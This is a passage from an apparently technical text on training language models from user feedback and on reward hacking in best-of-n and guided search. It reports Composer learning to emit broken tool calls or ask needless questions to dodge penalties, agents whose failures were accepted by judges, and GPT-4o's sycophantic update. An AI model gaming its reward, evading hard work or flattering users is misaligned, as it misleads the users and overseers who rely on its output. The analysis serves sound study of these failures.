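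The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed if the number of requests stayed the same. If the only change had been to remove 21% of suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. The figures are therefore consistent with a model that mainly learned when to show nothing, although it may also have dropped some good suggestions and improved others.

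### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the work. In March 2026 the company described a further training stage that uses real users.

Each cycle begins when Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

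Jackson and colleagues report the following changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are the company's own results, published without sample sizes or confidence intervals, but effects of this size are measurable. If 10% of interactions normally lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, a test needs about 144,000 interactions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 3.13%. Detecting the same relative change in hearts would take about 16 million per group.

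The results don't show that the code got better. If Cursor's rewards came from the same user behaviours that the test measured, the test shows only that training changed those behaviours as intended. Faster replies may also have made users less likely to complain.

### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient is an average over outputs from the current model. After a single update, the logged outputs come from a slightly different policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. To reuse them without bias, the developer multiplies each trajectory's term by an importance weight, which compares how probable the output is under the two policies:

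$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The users' replies cancel out because users are equally likely to give a particular reply to a given text whichever model wrote it. The correction is right on average, but its noise grows quickly with the length of the output.

Whatever text comes before a token, the ratio $\rho_t$ averages 1 under the old policy:

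$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s_t)} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = 1.$$

Suppose the ratio for each token has a variance of $c$, so the average of its square is $1+c$. Averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the first gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = (1+c)^T, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = (1+c)^T - 1.$$

As a rule of thumb, $(1+c)^T$ old samples then provide as much information as one fresh sample. The table shows this number for ratios with a standard deviation of 1% and 5%.

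| Output | Tokens | Old samples per fresh one, 1% | Old samples per fresh one, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion | 20 | 1.002 | 1.05 |
| The tenant's conversation | 600 | 1.06 | 4.5 |
| Long answer | 5,000 | 1.6 | 264,000 |
| Long agent run | 131,000 | 490,000 | about $10^{142}$ |

Jain states that the policy-gradient formula works only with samples from the policy being updated. A company could still use somewhat older data for short code suggestions by applying importance weights, if it had saved the old model's probabilities. These weights are useless for long agent runs unless the model has barely changed.

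PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own clipped probability ratio, rather than by the product of the ratios across the response. This is much less noisy, but biased because it ignores how changes to earlier tokens affect the chance of reaching the current one.

The same ratio can make it hard to measure how far a policy has moved. Many training programs estimate the KL divergence with $(r-1) - \log r$, where $r$ is the reference policy's probability for a sampled output divided by the current policy's. This is less noisy than $-\log r$ alone while the two policies are close, but its variance grows drastically as they diverge. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated environments, therefore uses $-\log r$. Composer 2's training system also loads new weights while the model is partway through a run, to keep its data closer to the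 current policy.

Another reason to use fresh data, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that old data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, users may welcome clarifying questions when the model asks them only occasionally. Data collected then would keep rewarding questions even after the model had begun asking them constantly, while fresh data would show that users had become irritated.

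Slow feedback makes it hard to keep training data fresh. Composer currently gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a signal such as a return visit the next day would arrive about five checkpoints later. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and users to return only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

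Even fresh data give a noisy gradient, so Composer's training needs large batches. Halving the noise takes four times as many interactions, which take four times as long to collect at the same traffic. A small company could wait longer between updates, but its model would improve more slowly.

### Which earlier methods still work

In simulation, Cursor can use nearly all the standard methods. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes making several attempts at each problem and comparing their rewards, without dividing by length or standard deviation as GRPO does. Cursor's system can also save and copy the state of a running computer, including its memory, so a developer could restart an agent from any step.

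Group comparison fails with live users because it needs scores for several responses to the same prompt, and a programmer sees only one edit. Cursor could generate seven more edits in the background, but only a reward model could score them. DAPO's resampling fails for the same reason.

Restarting from an intermediate step fails too. Cursor could copy a programmer's files as they were before a bad edit, but it could not copy the programmer. This rules out measuring a step's value with repeated continuations, as VinePPO does, or using them to label steps automatically, as Math-Shepherd does. A simulated programmer could replace the real one, but Jackson and colleagues use live data to avoid the errors of simulated users.

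A baseline that depends on the context still works, because a critic can learn to predict rewards from the log alone. It is also far more useful here than with hearts, where a constant baseline removed about 0.1% of the variance. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 1 and a rejected one 0, and programmers accept 10% of suggestions in half of all contexts and 50% in the other half. If gradient sizes are unrelated to the reward, a constant baseline removes 30% of the variance, and one that depends on the context removes 43%.

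Reward-to-go also becomes useful again, because a coding session can contain many reactions, and an edit accepted early in the session isn't evidence about the code the agent writes later. Temporal-difference errors can divide credit more finely, but they rely on the critic's predictions of what this user would have done next, which Cursor can't check by rerunning the session.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

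Composer sometimes produced an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts never received a negative reward.

Discarding an example may seem neutral, but it gives that output an advantage of exactly zero. Let $K$ be 1 if Cursor keeps an example and 0 if it discards it. The expected update is

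$$\mathbb{E}\big[K\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

which is what the model would get if every broken call earned a reward equal to the baseline $b$. Cursor has not published Composer's reward values, so suppose they are the same as in Jain's example. With no baseline, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, which is worse than the broken call's 0. With a baseline of 0.10, even an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worse, because it earns 0.05 while the broken call counts as 0.10.

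A baseline normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Cursor applied it only to the examples it kept, and which examples it kept depended on what the model did. Training never directly reinforced broken calls, but it didn't penalise them either. As it made failed attempts less likely, some of their probability moved to broken calls. DAPO also discards data, but it drops whole groups whose advantages are already zero, so it doesn't create this incentive. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

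The second gap involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from ever reversing, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

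In Jain's reward for Tab, showing nothing is meant to earn zero, because a missing suggestion does the programmer little harm. But the value of a clarifying question depends on the edit that follows. Suppose an accepted edit earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and the model has a 20% chance of making an acceptable edit immediately. If a question would raise that chance to 60%, asking is worth 0.35 and editing immediately −0.05. If the question wouldn't change the chance, asking only delays the same poor edit. Giving every question a reward of zero encourages the model to ask in both cases, because zero is higher than −0.05.

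It also discourages some useful questions. If the model would succeed 30% of the time without asking and 90% of the time after asking, the immediate edit earns 0.05 and the question earns zero, so training favours the edit. Crediting the question with the later edit's reward would correct both errors, although unnecessary questions would also need a penalty because users dislike them. Training Meta's assistant on hearts roughly halved the share of its messages that ended with a follow-up question. In both systems, the reward for asking a question poorly reflected what the user's answer made possible.

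A model that avoids risky edits may also look better in an A/B test. If Cursor calculates the persistence rate as a share of the edits made, a model can raise that rate by skipping the riskiest edits, even if its other edits are no better. The persistence rate is therefore hard to interpret without the editing rate.

### Learning from what users write

An accepted edit or a complaint gives the training program one number, but a written reply may explain what was wrong. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two comments, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might be scored 0.8, although they call for different changes.

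Written corrections are also much more common than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They found that users retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or added detail, in 26.51% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages.

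Jin and colleagues asked a model to rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original, then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users in that experiment were simulated, and their comments pointed to a wrong step that human annotators had already identified, so the feedback was more reliable than a typical complaint.

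For ordinary conversations, the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was training. As a result, some of the users' complaints may not fit the answers they now follow. Jin and colleagues found quality filtering essential when learning from such noisy data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the reply to assign credit to individual tokens, without generating a new answer. They compute the probability of the $i$-th token twice. The first value, $p_i$, uses the original history, and the second, $q_i$, also includes the user's next message in the prompt. The token's advantage is

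$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

If the tenant complains that a draft is too aggressive, the probability of the word "demand" might fall from 20% to 4%, giving the word an advantage of −1.6. The greeting would keep about the same probability and get an advantage near zero. In the examples the team examined, replies on an unrelated subject also produced advantages near zero.

Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for their user feedback improved an 8-billion-parameter model on all five tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Training the larger model on randomly chosen conversations raised its AlpacaEval win rate only to 50.7% and lowered its score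 on the difficult prompts from 14.0% to 13.4%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't calculate importance weights because OpenAI's models had written the logged answers and the token probabilities were not available, so they accepted a biased objective. They also warn that the method doesn't distinguish ordinary users from those who deliberately steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

The method may also discourage useful clarifying questions. Suppose the model asks which country the tenant lives in and she replies "Scotland". With that reply in its prompt, the model no longer needs to ask. If the probability of the question falls from 50% to 5%, its total advantage is −2.3, and training makes the question less likely even though it produced the necessary information.

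*OpenClaw-RL (2026)* separates evaluative signals, which indicate how well an action went, from directive signals, which indicate what to change. Directive signals provide more detail for individual tokens but are rarer, because not every reply contains a usable correction. The system therefore combines both in one update.

A developer can also write the correction. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens in which one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that turn, such as a list of available tools, and trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produces with the hint. This update applies only to the faulty turn, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole run. A person or another program must identify the mistake, and Cursor published no comparison that isolates the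 method's effect.

Luo and colleagues instead train the model to produce an answer $y$ given both the request $x$ and the feedback $c$ that the answer received. After training, the developer puts favourable feedback $c^+$ in the prompt. In the ideal case, the model then follows

$$\pi(y\mid x,c^+) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(c^+\mid x,y).$$

They report that this matches or outperforms GRPO in pilot experiments and argue that it avoids the risk of reward hacking. But their derivation shows that this distribution maximises $\log P(c^+\mid x,y)$ minus a KL penalty, so if users praise flattering answers, asking the model for an answer that earns praise will still favour flattery.

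Sometimes users correct the output themselves. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers eventually left in place. The system records the text before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system extracts whatever is between the two recorded passages. A second language model shortens this to a piece that the code-completion model could reasonably have suggested, and a verifier removes unsuitable examples.

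The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the programmer's code provides a target for every token, the method doesn't have to divide a single reward among the tokens. But it treats the final code as correct, and a programmer may leave a bug in place or keep a mediocre suggestion because rewriting it isn't worth the effort.

### When users don't know that the model failed

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how such errors build up when a model learns from its users every night. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. One type of judge was a separate, frozen model that read the user's reaction but not the result.

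An early version of this judge counted polite remarks as approval even when the user had given up. Three of five runs on a simulated shopping site collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs using this version stayed close to those trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. The accepted examples were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to have worse final performance (rank correlation −0.81).

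In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Reading the customers' replies more accurately would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the agent had failed. Similarly, a programmer may accept code without noticing a hidden bug. Real customers may behave differently from simulated ones, and larger models may cope better with bad examples.

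## Reward hacking in search over candidate answers

A scorer's errors can do harm even when its scores aren't used for training. A best-of-n search picks the highest-scoring of n answers, which may be good or merely overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Comparing more answers often improves the result at first. Whether the improvement lasts depends mainly on how often the scorer makes very large errors and which answers it makes them on.

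### When errors are unrelated to quality

Suppose the quality $V$ of the letters a model writes for the tenant follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an error $X$ with the same distribution, unrelated to quality, so the score is $U = V + X$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of an answer with score $u$, which in this case is

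$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u] = u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Quality and error have equal variances, so on average half of any high score is error. The best of 1,000 letters scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. Adding more candidates raises both the quality and the error.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a phrase that inflates its score by at least 10 extra points, and that among these letters, the chance that the extra error exceeds $x$ points is $10/x$.

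| Candidates | Winner's quality, normal errors | Chance that a candidate has an extra error | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 0.02 |

Among 10,000 letters, about ten contain such a phrase, and the one with the largest error nearly always wins. That letter is about as good as one picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds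 an intermediate case in which the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, and quality levels off.

Kwa and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the errors are probably not independent of quality.

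Normally distributed scoring errors can also do harm if the scorer is less consistent about bad answers than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. With two of each, the top scores average 1.6 for the correct answers and 1.1 for the wrong ones. With four of each, these averages are about equal. With 500 of each, they are 4.0 and 6.1, so the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong. Gui and colleagues find that normal errors of this kind can make best-of-n worse than picking an answer at random.

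### The top of the ranking

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking of everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $m(u)$ be the average quality at that position. The highest of $n$ random positions has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the winner's average quality is

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,m(u)\,du.$$

With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that the winner comes from the top 0.1% of the ranking. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers therefore does little to predict the result of a large search. Gui and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that best-of-n can get worse only if $m(u)$ falls near the top. In candidate pools from several kinds of checkable task, they found such a fall rarely, and only in code generation.

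The winner's quality can change direction more than once as $n$ grows. If $m(u) = u - u^{10} + \tfrac12u^{100}$, it rises to 0.53 at three candidates, falls to 0.31 at 50 and climbs back to 0.46 at 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues state that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of it. This is too strong, though it does hold when $m(u)$ itself changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a decline over the range a developer has tested doesn't prove that quality keeps falling beyond it.

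### How far best-of-n can move the policy

The same density gives the KL divergence between the winners and the policy's ordinary answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\ln\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 0.64 for four candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an upper bound, because it is exact only when no single answer has a sizeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. For instance, if the top-scoring answer has a probability of 10% before selection, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

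Best-of-$n$ search can select only answers that the policy generates. If the policy produces a particular text with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $n$ candidates is at most $np$, so best-of-1,000 makes no answer more than 1,000 times more likely. Kwa and colleagues used an optimiser to find a token sequence that their reward model rated highly. The chat model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$, so no feasible best-of-$n$ search would find it. This limit doesn't apply to training, because training changes the policy.

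Training can also exploit heavy-tailed scores with less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, by giving slightly more probability to a few answers with extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this severe form of exploitation for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the winning score can grow no faster than a power of $\ln n$. That class excludes errors as extreme as those in the table above.

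Search changes neither the language model's weights nor the scorer, and the number of candidates, $n$, determines how strongly the score is optimised. A developer who finds that 1,000 candidates are too many can use 100 for the next request without having to reverse any training. Choosing between complete answers also avoids credit assignment. The scorer can pick one letter over another without anyone knowing which sentence made it score well, whereas a policy gradient has to divide that score among the tokens. Meta's CRRAFT optimiser combines search with training by training the policy on the winner of a best-of-four search.

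### The experiment with a synthetic judge

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2022. Tracing the full curve with human judges would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as true, or "gold", quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels, and then used them to score answers in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning with PPO.

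The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{BoN}} - \beta_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. A search that peaks at four candidates would return to its starting level at about 34. One that peaks at 1,000 would need about 50 billion candidates to do so, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

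Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization against the scorer. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. In that comparison, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the small model's score and the gold score, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

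Larger scorers were harder to exploit. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which quality peaked. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. The experiment leaves out human judges' mistakes because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct.

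Later work only partly supports the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fit methods that learn directly from preference pairs, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

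### Results with real scorers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse once $n$ passes a critical value. They also show that no selection method can fully make up for a poor scorer. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error on the policy's own answers. Let $C$ measure how rarely the policy writes the answers we want:

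$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is an ideal policy that writes only good answers. For every selection method, there is a case in which the loss compared with $\pi^*$ is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If 1% of the policy's answers are correct, $C$ is 100. A typical scoring error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 then allows a loss of 0.25, however many candidates the developer generates. The scorer can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the rare good answers.

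In their experiments, the result depended heavily on the scorer. With 8,192 candidates per school maths problem, best-of-n made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than answering once when the scorer had 1.4 billion parameters, but 13.1% more accurate when the scorer had 7 billion. Some scorers therefore remain useful in very large searches, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' finding that failures at the top of the ranking are rare.

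*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports much larger declines with the same 1.4-billion-parameter scorer and another small language model. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% at the best number of candidates to 1.7% at 512. The scorer rated wrong answers above correct ones so consistently that a search over many candidates almost always selected a wrong one.

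### Search guided by step scores

Beam search uses the scorer before an answer is complete. The model extends several partial solutions, a process reward model scores the extensions, and the program keeps the few with the highest scores and repeats. This brings back part of the credit assignment problem, because the scorer must estimate the value of an unfinished solution. The scorer's errors can also mislead the search at every step.

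*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how such a search loses every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Suppose only one of 16 partial solutions can still do so. The scorer rates it 1 point higher than the others on average, and the scoring errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the program keeps only the top-scoring partial solution, it discards the useful one 74% of the time. Keeping the top four reduces this to 39%.

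Beam search cannot recover a solution it has discarded. If each step has a 10% chance of eliminating the last useful candidate, 65% of ten-step searches fail. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is useful, but it also adds more useless ones that might score well by chance. Tree search can return to earlier branches, but it still uses the scores to choose which branches to explore, so overrated ones use up the search budget. Joo and Klabjan cite tests by Cinquin and colleagues in which tree search did worse than best-of-n, and the gap was larger in deeper searches.

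*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. Guided search was better with few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew. This happened both with scorers that judge whether a step is correct and with scorers that predict whether the final answer will be correct.

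Beam search can fail even when it scores partial answers by their true success rates, because an opening that usually fails may be the only route to an answer that always succeeds. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which beam search does much worse than sampling answers in proportion to their reward. For a 40-step answer to this problem, a beam of 524,000 partial answers would still be too narrow.

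Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, avoids keeping partial solutions that are too similar, because the scorer probably makes the same mistake on all of them. It chooses the set that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a score, $K_{ij}$ measures similarity between 0 and 1, and $B$ sets the size of the penalty. Four identical partial solutions incur a penalty of $4B$, while four completely different ones incur $2B$.

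The table shows accuracy with 16 candidates on a standard set of 500 maths problems and on the 2024 AIME.

| Language model | Method | 500 maths problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Best-of-n | 75.2% | 16.7% |
| | Beam search with step scores | 72.4% | 8.9% |
| | Maximin search | 76.8% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Best-of-n | 63.4% | 6.7% |
| | Beam search with step scores | 63.2% | 4.4% |
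| | Maximin search | 63.8% | 8.9% |

Maximin search reportedly improves on ordinary beam search by an average of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains, and two of the four tests have only 30 problems each. On the two larger tests, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. The explanation is better supported by a separate test in which Joo and Klabjan added strong random noise to the scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%.

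### Fewer candidates and softer selection

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer answers. In Yu and colleagues' test on school maths problems, stopping at the best number of candidates instead of 512 would have raised accuracy from 71.5% to 79.3%. Finding that number requires some answers whose true quality is known. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers, each with the scorer's rating and a measure of true quality, to find the point at which true quality peaks. The result applies only to the scorer and policy used for that sample.

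A developer can also reduce the pressure without changing $n$. Soft best-of-n picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score. For the four letters with scores of 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.66, $\lambda = 10$ gives the second letter a 64% chance and the fourth 29%. This helps when the leading scores are close. It doesn't help much against an extreme error, because even at $\lambda = 1$, a letter overrated by 10 points gets about 22,000 times the weight it deserves.

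Huang and colleagues use weights that grow more slowly, in proportion to how far each score exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second letter gets a 57% chance, the fourth 38%, the third 5% and the first none. The method also limits how much more likely any answer can become, so adding candidates eventually stops increasing the pressure towards high scores. This guarantee holds only if the scores have a fixed upper limit.

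With the 1.4-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6%, while Huang and colleagues' method raised it by 0.9%. With the 7-billion-parameter scorer, their method raised accuracy by 12.4% and best-of-n raised it by 13.1%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its main parameter but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 candidates.

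### Pessimistic scores, ensembles and exact checkers

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual answers, on the assumption that the scorer is less reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the policy. Its prediction error $\alpha(x,y)$ tends to be larger on unfamiliar text, and the search picks the answer with the highest value of

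$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the original score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Test | Scorer alone, best n | Scorer alone, n = 512 | Scorer with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

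The penalty helped on all three tests, even though its network was trained only on school maths problems. But on the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without the scorer worked better than combining the scorer with the penalty. The improvement on those tests is therefore as much evidence of a poor scorer as of a good penalty. The penalty would also lower the score of an excellent letter written in an unusual way.

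An ensemble combines several scorers, for example by averaging their scores. In the example with normal errors, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 letters from 2.29 to 2.90. If the errors of each pair of scorers had a correlation of 0.5, the quality would reach only 2.54. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four scorers share, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated. Taking the lowest score instead of the average rejects an answer if any scorer rates it poorly, but this also fails if every scorer overrates the same phrase.

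Exact checkers prevent reward hacking in whatever they check. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and a program recognises every correct solution without accepting any wrong ones, the chance of finding a correct solution among $n$ candidates is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is 63% for 100 candidates and 99.996% for 1,000, and it never falls as $n$ grows. Agrawal and colleagues also rely on an exact checker in training, and use step scores only when it rejects every answer. Exact checkers are not available for tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord, because no program can recognise the best one.

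## Reward hacking when users supply the reward

When a model is trained on user feedback, an answer that pleases one person for the wrong reason can change what the model writes for everyone else, whereas a best-of-n search gives an overrated answer only to the person who asked. The best-known suspected case of this kind of training failure is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025.

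### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving them good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" when combined. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback likely amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy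 worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account includes no test removing only the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed.

A small example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the original reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.08 towards flattery. After two changes the honest reply still leads by 0.04. After three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. If training maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, it ends at

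$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{flattering})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{honest})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the flattering reply's lead in score. Let $\beta$ be 0.02, and let the starting policy write only these two replies, equally often. The trained model then flatters 0.2% of the time with any one of the changes, 12% with two and 88% with all three.

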